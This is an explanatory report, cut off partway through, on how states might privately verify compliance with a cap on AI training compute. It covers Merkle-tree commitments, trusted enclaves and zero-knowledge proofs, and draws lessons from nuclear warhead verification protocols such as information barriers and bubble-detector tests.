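# Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs as ways to check AI treaty compliance in private

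## What a private compliance check must show, and to whom

Verification is how each party to an international agreement checks that the others are complying. In nuclear arms control, the practice has been refined over decades. There is no AI treaty of this kind yet, but since about 2023 a small number of researchers have been working on the checks that one would need. Most of their proposals start with computing power, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and chips are easier to count than data or algorithms, which fit on a disk. A treaty might therefore cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train any one model.

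To show that a training run stayed within such a cap, its owner would have to produce the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and the code, which are the things a rival would most like to steal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes the two sides using roles from computer security. The Prover owns the chips and the secrets, and in the treaty case is a state together with the companies on its territory. The Verifier demands evidence, and may be a rival government or a third body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes as a worst case that the Prover means to break the rules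 in secret and the Verifier means to use the inspection to steal weights, code and data.

Both parties could accept a short verdict, "compliant" or "not compliant", that the Verifier has reason to believe and that reveals nothing else. An article in Lawfare describes how cryptography might produce such a verdict. One party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can confirm that the right program ran on the right data.

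### One training run, one cap

An example used throughout this report takes its numbers from a real model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report by the technology company Meta, describes a language model with 405 billion parameters (weights). Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), put its training at about 3.8×10^25 operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Suppose a treaty sets a cap of 10^26 operations, the figure in a US executive order that the government revoked in 2025. The training run would comply, at 38% of the limit, though it would exceed the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Meta published this model, so the example only pretends that it is secret, but a state with a military model of the same size would need to show compliance without revealing the model.

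Announcing the exact training total would reveal how much data the developer used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of data. Anyone who knows the total and the size of the model can therefore calculate that the developer used about 15.6 trillion tokens. Confirming only that the total is under 10^26 operations reveals far less. A count of the chips is not enough to show compliance. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, 16,384 chips running at full speed would reach the cap in 71 days, so the Verifier also needs to know what they were doing and for how long.

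Baker and colleagues stress that whether a cap on operations makes anyone safer is a separate question. Cankaya thinks totals are too coarse for most worthwhile rules, such as a ban on certain uses of a model, and would record evidence of every workload. The cap is still a good test case because it is one of the simplest rules a treaty could contain.

### Certification and authentication

Nuclear inspectors faced this conflict first, when they wanted to measure warheads whose design the owner could not reveal. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), use the arms-control terms for the two demands. In certification, the host (the Prover) assures itself that the instrument leaks nothing secret. In authentication, the inspector (the Verifier) assures itself that the instrument works as designed and that its readings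 are genuine. Authentication is necessary because the instrument usually stays with the host between visits, which gives the host time to tamper with it.

Each demand is fairly easy to meet alone. Meeting both is hard because each side wants the last private look at the machine, according to MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. MacArthur and colleagues wrote in their slides for the same meeting that the two sides "can't both have it last". During that last look, an inspector could add a hidden transmitter, or a host could add a switch that turns the light green.

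A partial remedy is to choose the instrument at random. The two sides design it together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then randomly picks one copy to use in the inspection and another to take home and dismantle. A host that rigs every copy risks being caught when the inspector's laboratory examines one, while rigging a single copy helps only if the inspector happens to pick it for the inspection. The procedure works only if every copy is watched continuously, and MacArthur and colleagues concede that it can become cumbersome and expensive.

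The lottery works poorly in a data centre. The Prover owns the thousands of machines that hold the evidence, and inspectors can prove much less by taking apart an advanced processor than by taking apart a radiation detector. Cankaya treats any processor as untrustworthy, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made and assembled it at home. Under that rule, no single chip can satisfy both the Chinese and American governments.

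### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers have more exact terms for what a good check achieves, which Glaser and colleagues illustrate with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, he accepts that the bags held the same number.

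Completeness means that a true claim passes. If the bags match and Alice follows the steps, the last two buckets will match. Soundness means that a false claim passes only with a small, known probability. If the bags differ, Alice can pass only by preparing an uneven pair that hides the difference, and Bob will leave that pair uncounted one time in ten. Her chance of passing six rounds is one in a million. Zero knowledge means that Bob learns nothing except that the claim is true, because the figure he counts at the end is the secret number plus a much larger random one, and he cannot separate them.

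For the training run, completeness requires the check to return "compliant" if the run used 3.8×10^25 operations. Soundness requires that a run of 1.2×10^26 operations have only a negligible probability of getting the same result. Zero knowledge requires that the Verifier be unable to tell a run of 3.8×10^25 operations from one of 9.8×10^25.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

Alice put her buckets on the table before Bob made his choice, so she could not adjust them afterwards. A commitment does the same job for digital records. It is a short value that fixes a record without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. The Prover attaches a random number to the record, hashes the two together and gives the Verifier the result. Without the random number, the Verifier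 could hash likely guesses and look for a match.

A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, is a better commitment to a training log than one hash of the entire log, because with one hash the Prover would have to reveal the whole log to prove anything about a line of it. Suppose the Prover divides the log into four records, A, B, C and D, which show 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9 times 10^25 operations.

1. The Prover hashes each record, which gives a, b, c and d.
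2. It hashes a and b together into ab, and c and d together into cd.
3. It hashes ab and cd together into a single value, the root, and gives only that to the Verifier.

Months later the Verifier asks to see record C. The Prover hands over C with its random number, plus the two hashes d and ab. The Verifier hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab, and compares the result with the root. If C had changed since the commitment, the result would not match the root. A, B and D stay hidden. For a million records, the Prover needs to supply only twenty hashes. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes, before training starts, one hash that covers the model's design, the root of the dataset and the root of the starting weights.

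A commitment stops the Prover from changing a record later, but it doesn't show that the record is true. The Prover could commit to a log of a run that never happened, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add a device on the network links between the machines as an outside check. Opening record C also reveals its contents. The Prover needs a stronger method to show that all four records sum to less than 10^26 without opening any of them.

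### Three ways to compute a verdict

An enclave, formally called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected area of a chip whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Both sides study the checking program beforehand. The Prover's records enter in encrypted form, the program adds up the four figures and compares the sum with the cap, and the chip signs the verdict along with a fingerprint of the software it loaded. The Verifier has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who holds the chip's signing key can in principle issue valid statements without the chip.

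With a zero-knowledge proof, the Verifier doesn't have to trust the machine that ran the calculation. The Prover runs it on any hardware and produces a proof, which the Verifier checks on its own computers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts the existing systems by what they certify: that a committed model produced a given output, that each training step ran as declared on committed data, or that the training had a particular property, such as a promised amount of noise added to protect privacy. Proving that four hidden numbers stay under a cap takes little computation, but proving that they describe a real training run takes a lot. Even for a model's ordinary outputs, Gloria Z puts the slowdown from proving at several orders of magnitude.

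Secure multiparty computation is for when both sides have something to hide. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), describe it as a protocol in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from private inputs. The result is correct, no party learns more than the result, and no party can base its input on another's. Checking the compute cap does not require it, because the cap is public and only the Prover has secrets. A test for dangerous abilities might, because the Verifier would want to hide the questions so that the Prover could not prepare the model for them, and the Prover would want to hide the model.

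### Accuracy, compliance and coverage

Even a flawless verdict applies only to the records that were checked. According to Gloria Z, the Verifier must determine whether the declared run happened as described, whether it obeyed the rule, and whether the declaration covers everything. Enclaves and proofs mainly address the first two questions. Baker and colleagues divide the third, coverage, into two parts: undeclared work on chips that the Verifier knows about, and chips that the Verifier does not know about.

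It is hard to show that monitoring covers all of an operator's computing. An enclave's signed statement describes one virtual machine, and the operator may be able to start a second one beside it that bypasses all monitoring. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. If 1% of that capacity goes undeclared, it performs 10^17 operations a second. At that rate it would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a draft treaty from MIRI, in about 116 days, but would take about 32 years to reach a cap of 10^26. A treaty with a lower limit therefore needs much more complete monitoring.

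The standard response is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the Verifier checks the register, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested power readings as a cross-check on Nvidia's A100 chips and found that they can leave a large amount of hidden work undetected. In the worst case, the hidden work that a reading could not rule out exceeded the declared capacity of the whole machine. One deliberate cheating schedule hid at least 41% of capacity. The bound on hidden work fell to 5.9% only under the tightest restrictions, with the Verifier able to re-run the declared work. For the same 10,000 chips, those shares are as follows.

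| Hidden share of capacity | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 days | 32 years |
| 5.9% | 20 days | 5.4 years |
| 41% | 3 days | 282 days |

Chips at unknown sites are even harder to account for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all traffic in and out of a declared cluster, but does not cover undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that without active concealment, facilities are mostly detectable down to the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s. With concealment, it cannot rule out hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 16,384 chips in the example fall within that range, so a state could prove that its declared run stayed under the cap while a second, hidden cluster of the same size exceeded it.

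### Cheats who do not want to be caught

No inspection catches everything, and a treaty may not need one that does. Aumann and Lindell define a covert adversary as a party that will cheat, but only if it expects to get away with it. They attach a number to each protocol, the deterrence factor: whoever tries to cheat faces detection with at least that probability. At a factor of one half, a cheat may still succeed half the time. Cankaya applies the idea to AI treaties. Cheating does not pay when

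p × C > G,

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the expected gain. If exposure would cost a state ten times what it hopes to win, any p above 10% is enough. Random sampling can supply that cheaply. When 1% of the committed records are false, opening 300 at random turns up at least one of them about 95% of the time.

The condition can fail because G is too large or C is too small. Since p cannot exceed 1, nothing deters a state for which G is larger than C, and a government that expected lasting dominance from a secret model might judge that it is. C shrinks when a cheating state has an excuse. A hash mismatch may come from a hidden run, a software fault or a cosmic ray, and a Verifier who treated every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement with false alarms. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly close investigations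 that ends in a finding of error or malice.

Baker and colleagues observe that a rational cheat picks the route where detection is least likely, so the chance of detection for the whole regime is roughly that of its weakest part. Sampling a declared cluster more heavily does not raise the chance of finding an undeclared one.

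## Nuclear warheads: sealed electronics against a physical zero-knowledge test

Arms-control inspectors have rarely had to examine a warhead. The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which satellites can photograph, and counted warheads only through the missile or aircraft that carried them. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the treaties took this form because the negotiators wanted to prevent a surprise attack, and a warhead in a storage bunker can't take part in one. Deeper cuts would have to cover stored warheads too. The host would then show an inspector a closed container and say that it holds a warhead due for dismantling.

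Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, some of which escape through the container wall, so readings taken outside reveal a lot about the object, and can include design details that the host must keep secret. Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have tried to protect those details with electronics that take the reading and hide it. In 2012, three researchers proposed a test that never takes the secret reading. Choosing between these approaches is much like choosing between an enclave and a zero-knowledge proof.

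### Information barriers

An information barrier is a sealed system containing a radiation detector and a computer. The detector takes a full, secret measurement, the computer compares it with an agreed standard, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, divide these systems by the standard they use. An attribute system tests for a few properties the two sides have agreed on, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template system compares the object's radiation "fingerprint" with one recorded earlier from a warhead the inspector accepts as genuine.

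One important attribute system came out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on ways to place surplus weapons plutonium under international inspection. The Initiative's experts found that every method the IAEA already used on civilian plutonium could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on AVNG, a machine that checked whether plutonium was present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 (as it is in weapons-grade material), and whether the mass exceeded 2 kilograms. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for the machine and Russian scientists built it. They demonstrated it at Sarov, in Russia, in June 2009, seven years after the Initiative ended.

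American laboratories had begun with templates. Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) in 1988, and the US government tried it on warheads and components during the 1990s. Between 1999 and 2001, Sandia National Laboratories adapted it into TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System), which identified various types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States takes warheads apart. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) find it remarkable that TRIS does this with only 16 numbers, the gamma-ray counts in 16 energy bands.

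Attribute tests are easier to cheat than template tests because once the parties agree on a threshold, the host knows how much material it can remove. The US government has said that 4 kilograms of plutonium could hypothetically be enough for a bomb, and a host could take 1.9 kilograms out of a 4-kilogram core and still pass a 2-kilogram test. A template would be much more likely to expose the removal. But the template is secret, so it needs protection between inspections. The inspector also needs reason to believe that the warhead it came from was real.

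Both kinds of system depend on electronics that one side has held in private. Yan and Glaser call the two dangers a trapdoor, which would pass a fake, and a side channel, which would leak the measurement. Thomas Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for the Trilateral Initiative, counted the authentication of instruments among its unresolved problems, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). If the IAEA built the machine, the states would want to examine it first, and the experts thought this review could take 18 months. If the states built it, the IAEA would be relying on the parties it was inspecting. The experts preferred to have the states build several copies and let the IAEA take one away to study.

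Random choice is a good defence against crude tampering, but it is weaker against two attacks that Philippe and d'Errico (2020) discuss in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*. They point out that an adversary can alter hardware below the level of a transistor and may be able to extract a device's cryptographic keys. A laboratory that dismantles a copy could easily miss the alteration, and extracting the keys leaves the hardware looking normal.

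Nuclear-weapon states seem to have the engineering skill they need. China's Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry, where Yan works, completed a six-attribute system in 2011 that functions much like one US laboratories had shown to Russian officials in 2000. Almost every nuclear-weapon state has experience designing such barriers, according to Yan and Glaser, but the states have no common standard for one they would all trust.

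### A measurement whose result both sides know in advance

In the marble game, Bob could safely count the last two buckets because Alice had hidden her secret number under a much larger random one. Glaser and colleagues proposed to do the same to a neutron image. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. In their 2012 design, each detector has a counter that runs from 0 to 7 and then starts again at 0. The host secretly sets two counters to the same random value, say 5. If the neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead move the counter on by 4, it stops at 1, because 5 + 4 = 9, which wraps round to 1. The inspector learns nothing from the 1, since every starting value was equally likely. The twin counter, behind an identical warhead, also stops at 1, apart from some statistical noise. If plutonium is missing from the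 second warhead, a different number of neutrons gets through and the two readings differ.

Counters of this kind would probably need electronics, which again raises the question of whether anyone has tampered with them. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2013) replaced the counters with bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can make it burst into a visible bubble, which stays in place. Bubbles from several exposures therefore add up, and the host can load a detector in advance by exposing it to neutrons.

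1. The two sides agree on a target count, say 1,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would record with no object in the beam.
2. The inspector announces how the containers should face the beam and which detector positions she wants to use.
3. The host, working alone, calculates how many bubbles a genuine warhead would let through at each position and preloads a pair of detectors with the difference. If the figure is 400, each detector in the pair gets 600. Opaque covers hide the bubbles.
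4. The inspector decides which detector of each pair goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under inspection.
5. The host exposes both objects to the same number of neutrons.
6. The two sides count the bubbles. If the objects are identical, every detector shows about 1,000.

The preload is in effect the negative of the warhead's image, so the two add up to a uniform grey. The inspector knew beforehand that the count would be 1,000, so she learns nothing about the design from it. She must also learn nothing from the random scatter. Counts like these vary by about their square root, which is 32 for a count of 1,000. If the host could preload exactly 600 bubbles every time, only the other 400 would vary, and the scatter would be 20. An inspector who noticed that could work out the secret 400. The preload must therefore have its own natural scatter, so that the total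 varies as it would if all 1,000 bubbles had come from a single exposure.

Suppose the host presents a fake that adds 550 bubbles at this position instead of 400. With an honest preload, the detector behind the fake would read 1,150, which is off target by nearly five times the normal scatter. To hide this, the host could preload one detector of the pair with 450 and hope that it ends up behind the fake. But the inspector assigns the detectors after they are loaded. If she puts that detector behind the genuine warhead instead, the fake reads 1,150 and the genuine warhead reads 850.

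A cheat therefore has a 1/2 chance of escaping detection in each round. Over N rounds, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1/2)^N, which is about 97% for five rounds and over 99% for seven. In the marble game, a cheat had only a one in ten chance of escaping detection, because Bob could check the other nine pairs. Nobody can check spare pairs of preloaded detectors this way, because anyone who reads a preload learns the warhead's image, whereas opening a bucket reveals only a random number of marbles.

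These odds hold only if a wrong pairing always shows up in the counts. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, also consider a measurement that misses a wrong pairing one time in ten. With two objects, a cheating host would then escape detection in a round with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and five rounds would catch it 95% of the time. Testing more objects at once takes fewer exposures per warhead. With one reference, nine inspected items and ten sets of detectors, the host's best plan is to present either one fake or nine, and a random assignment suits that plan one time in ten. The host then escapes detection in a round with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Two such rounds catch the host 96% of the time and take 20 exposures for nine warheads, whereas five rounds with a single pair take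 ten exposures for one.

### Simulations and experiments

The 2012 simulations used neutrons of 14 MeV (million electronvolts), which are energetic enough to penetrate a warhead. When Glaser and colleagues removed 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead core, the difference between the two sets of readings showed a clear pattern. An attribute test with a 2-kilogram threshold would not detect that loss from a 4-kilogram core. Substituting lead or plutonium dioxide for the metal was also detectable. In 2013, the researchers simulated the bubble-detector version using a model of the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that weapons scientists use to calibrate imaging equipment. They replaced its tungsten rings with lead rings of the same size and set the alarm threshold so that 5% of genuine objects would fail and need a retest. With 60 to 65 detectors, fewer than 1% of the fakes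 passed. The full proposal appeared in *Nature* in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

Philippe and colleagues then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. A row of seven bubble detectors stood behind it, about 110 centimetres from a source of 14-MeV neutrons. They exposed one object identical to the reference and four fakes ten times each, then added up the bubbles. The target total was 1,191 per detector. The P-value in the table is the probability that an identical object would, by chance, deviate from the target at least as much as the tested object did.

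| Object under the hood | P-value |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube added | below 10^-16 |
| One steel cube removed | 3×10^-16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The last fake is the hardest to detect. An inspector who rejects anything below 0.05 would catch it but would also reject one honest object in twenty, while a cutoff of 0.01 would let the fake through. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for changes this small. Their experiment covered one orientation and one neutron energy, with no nuclear material. It also left out the inspector's choice, since every object was tested with detectors preloaded for the reference. It showed that the preloading works and that the noise behaves as the theory requires. The team used electronics only at the end,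 when a commercial reader photographed the tubes and software counted the bubbles. By then the count is no longer secret if the host is honest, and the team checked the software by counting bubbles by eye on large prints.

Fast neutrons interact in similar ways with different isotopes of an element, so a host might be able to replace weapons-grade plutonium, which is more than 90% plutonium-239, with reactor-grade plutonium, which is about 60%, without being detected. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hecla and Danagoulian simulated a remedy in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018), and Engel and Danagoulian tested a simpler version on real objects in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019). Both teams used much slower neutrons, with energies of 1 to 200 electronvolts. Many heavy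 isotopes absorb these neutrons strongly at particular energies, called resonances, and each isotope has its own set.

An accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute produced the neutrons in pulses, and their arrival times at a detector about 15 metres away gave their energies. A cylinder with 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 millimetres of tungsten stood in for weapons-grade plutonium. To protect its secrets, the host places an "encrypting filter" between the object and the detector. The filter is a stack of metal plates whose composition the inspector doesn't know. The inspector sees only the combined absorption of the object and the filter, once with the reference and once with the candidate.

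In runs of about five minutes, the test detected cylinders with the metals in the wrong proportions (50:50 and 10:90). A rectangular block with the right thickness of each metal along the beam passed head-on (P = 0.42) but failed when turned 45 or 90 degrees. Identical cylinders passed at all three angles. The host has to provide a new filter for each angle, because an inspector could otherwise work out the shape by comparing the readings.

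Engel and Danagoulian do not claim that their method is zero-knowledge. The combined reading sets an upper limit on what the object can contain, so the filter has to be thick enough to make that limit useless. In their simulations, a filter with 1.8 kilograms of plutonium left the inspector unable to tell whether the core weighed nothing or more than a critical mass. The host would also have to remove the core from the warhead before the measurement, since the surrounding explosive could weaken the beam about a thousandfold. The detector and its timing are electronic, so they too would have to be authenticated. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspectors supply n identical instruments and the host take apart all but two. The chance that two rigged instruments escape inspection is then 2/[n(n − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten instruments.

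### Sandia's objections and the replies

In September 2014 a panel met at Sandia to examine the bubble-detector protocol. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) records the panel's conclusions. One member, Duncan MacArthur of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had already taken part in an exercise in which the protocol's designers invited others to attack it.

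The panel's most serious objection was that a match only shows that two objects are alike. Suppose every container is empty. Each lets through enough neutrons to produce 1,000 bubbles, the host preloads nothing, and every detector reads 1,000 however the inspector assigns them. More rounds would not expose the fraud. The inspector needs at least one warhead that she has independent grounds to believe is genuine, and under this protocol that warhead has to be present, with an unbroken record of custody, at every later test.

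The designers accept that the test needs one genuine warhead as a reference. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). Philippe and colleagues would take the reference from a missile or aircraft in service, chosen by the inspector. Engel and Danagoulian would pick one at random during an unannounced visit to a missile base. The reasoning is that a state that armed its own missiles with fakes would give up its deterrent. Marleau and colleagues reply that a state could still plant a single fake in advance. They suggest drawing several warheads at random from a large missile field and testing them against one another, so that the state would have to plant fakes almost everywhere. They found no way to avoid guarding the reference for years afterwards. They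 left to future research whether a protocol could compare a warhead today with the reference as it was on the day the inspectors accepted it.

The secret is also safe only as long as everything matches. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the detector in the example would read 600 and the inspector could deduce the 400. If the object stood slightly out of line, its edges would appear in the counts. Even an error too small to notice in one test could add up over many. An inspector would also want to see the system reject a fake before trusting it to accept a real warhead, but a rejection leaks information.

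Part of the answer, which Glaser and colleagues had already suggested in 2013 and the panel also reached, is for the host to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The inspector can then see that some counts are wrong but not where they belong in the image. Marleau and colleagues were unsure whether the spread of the counts might still reveal something. To prevent a wrong dose, Philippe and colleagues have each side monitor the neutron source with its own equipment. They also see an advantage in the leak, since a host who cheats risks exposing its warhead's design. In the terms of Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary, this adds to the penalty for being caught. But an honest host with a badly aligned warhead runs the same risk and might therefore refuse the test.

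Warheads also differ from software in how easily a test can be repeated. Marleau and colleagues illustrate this with a digital proof in which Alice shows that she knows the prime factors of a huge number M. Finding square roots in arithmetic that wraps round at M is easy with the factors and practically impossible without them. Bob picks a number, squares it and sends Alice the result, X. Alice picks a random R and sends back R² and X × R². Bob then asks for the square root of one of the two. Without the factors, Alice can prepare an answer to either request but not to both, so she passes each round with probability 1/2, the same as the dishonest host. A computer finishes the exchange in seconds, and twenty rounds reduce her chances to about one in a million.

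For a warhead, Marleau and colleagues estimate that each measurement would take from tens of minutes to hours, and they doubt that inspectors could make more than a few tens of measurements per object. The Princeton experiment supports the estimate. Each of its exposures lasted about four minutes, so ten took 40 minutes. At 40 minutes per object in each round, five rounds with two objects would need nearly seven hours of beam time. A stronger source or several detector arrays would shorten this but cost more.

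The panel's last concern was whether a test could convince anyone besides the inspector. In a classic zero-knowledge proof, the verifier cannot use the exchange to convince others, because he could have invented it. Cryptographers value this property, but it is a drawback in arms control because other governments will want to know that the host and the inspector are not colluding. A host might also fail a test on purpose to keep a rival guessing. The panel recalled that Saddam Hussein had wanted his neighbours to believe that he had nuclear weapons.

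### Use under a treaty

No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test to authenticate a warhead. Engel and Danagoulian wrote in 2019 that no treaty requiring verified dismantlement had been enacted, and in April 2026 Mayhew and colleagues still described verified global nuclear disarmament as hypothetical. By then the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia had expired without a replacement. A United Nations group of experts on the subject is due to start work in 2027. The closest example of regular use is at Pantex, where a predecessor of TRIS has confirmed the identity of plutonium cores in their containers since 1994, but there the United States is both the owner and the inspector.

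The Trilateral Initiative came closest to international use, and it ended at least as much because of politics as technology. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. In 2002 new governments in both countries declared the work a success and closed it, leaving each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. VCDNP reports that those negotiations never happened. Mayhew and colleagues also blame the loss of political momentum, as well as unanswered questions about how to authenticate equipment and what would count as irreversible. The initiative produced a working prototype but no agreement, and the same could happen with an AI treaty.

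### From warheads to training records

The inspector's late choice works just as well on AI data. Marleau and colleagues thought it valuable with any detection technology that responds to the relevant features of the object. The Verifier picks the records to test only after the Prover has handed over the root of a Merkle tree that covers its training log. Several of the physical difficulties disappear. Hashes don't need to be aligned, and repeating a challenge takes little effort. A Prover whose claim is false cannot complete the proof, so there is no failed image for the Verifier to study. Many modern digital proofs also don't require the Verifier to ask questions live, so an ally or an international body can check the same file for itself.

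Comparison with a reference carries over less well to AI. A state builds many warheads to one design, so one known to be genuine can serve as the standard for the rest. A large training run is usually one of a kind, so the Verifier has no known-good run to compare it with. A cap of 10^26 operations is closer to an attribute, like the 2-kilogram threshold, and has the same weakness, which is that the Prover knows the exact limit. It could, for instance, train two models with 9×10^25 operations each and try to combine them, unless the treaty counted the two runs together.

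A committed log of a run that never happened is the digital equivalent of the empty containers. A zero-knowledge proof that the log's total is under the cap will still be valid, because it only covers the log, and more rounds would not help. A warhead inspector can go to a missile base, where a weapon's location is evidence that it is real. The AI Verifier needs a comparable physical link between the log and the machines, such as the device that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would attach to the network. Both sides would then have to trust that device.

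## A verdict computed inside a confidential AI server

An enclave is the digital counterpart of an information barrier. Weapons laboratories built their barriers a few at a time, but Intel and AMD build enclaves into mass-produced server processors. In 2023, Nvidia introduced a "confidential" mode that extends the protection to its GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI).

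Several companies already use enclaves to offer private AI. Gloria Z discusses services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil, designed so that the company running the model cannot read what its users type. Before a user's phone sends anything, it requests an attestation from the server and checks which software the server has loaded. It then sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. A treaty inspector could make almost the same check. Gloria Z sees commercial demand for private AI as the best reason for optimism, because it gives companies a motive to build most of what an inspector would need.

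### From encrypted records to a signed verdict

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a machine of this kind, with Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Its processors can run a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that no software can read. The server's operator still allocates the memory and disk space but sees only encrypted data.

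Suppose the Prover has such a server and wants to show that its four-record training log obeys the cap. The records add up to 3.8×10^25 operations, and the Verifier already holds the root of their Merkle tree. *Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) describes a general procedure that fits this case.

1. The two sides agree on a short program and on two public inputs, the cap of 10^26 and the root of the tree.
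2. The Prover starts an enclave that contains the program and the two inputs. The chip hashes what it loads, from the start-up code to the program itself. The resulting hashes are called the measurement.
3. The Prover sends in the four records and their random numbers in encrypted form. The program hashes them, confirms that they lead to the agreed root, and adds up the operations.
4. The total is below the cap, so the program requests an attestation. The chip signs a short report containing the measurement, the verdict "compliant" and a random number that the Verifier has just supplied.

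The Verifier checks the report on its own computer. The signature must come from a genuine chip, as confirmed by a chain of certificates from the manufacturer, and the measurement must match the program that both sides studied, with the right cap and root. The random number shows that the Prover is not reusing an old report. These checks take little computation. Russinovich and colleagues give sizes of about 640 bytes for a compressed report from one type of AMD enclave and 2,355 bytes for one from Intel, and a laptop verified them in 13 and 27 milliseconds.

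The chip takes the measurement before the records arrive, so the report reveals nothing about them except the verdict. A Prover whose total was 1.2×10^26 could not obtain the report, because the agreed program would never request it and an altered program would have a different measurement. Both guarantees hold only if the trusted computing base works correctly. Here that means the chip, its built-in software, the operating system inside the enclave and the checking program. A mistake in the checking program would be just as harmful to a zero-knowledge proof. An undetected accidental fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, could also make the enclave sign a false verdict, whereas a zero-knowledge proof with the same fault would fail to verify.

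Adding up four numbers doesn't require a GPU, but GPUs make it possible to test whether the log describes a run that really happened. The Verifier could pick a stretch of the training at random, and the enclave could repeat it from the saved weights and compare the results. A more thorough option is to do all the training inside enclaves, using agreed software that counts the operations and writes the log. Gloria Z suggests similar logging for models in everyday use. Repeating a few samples might occupy only a few servers. Training inside enclaves would put all 16,384 GPUs in confidential mode for the whole run, so even a modest slowdown would be expensive.

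### The cost in speed

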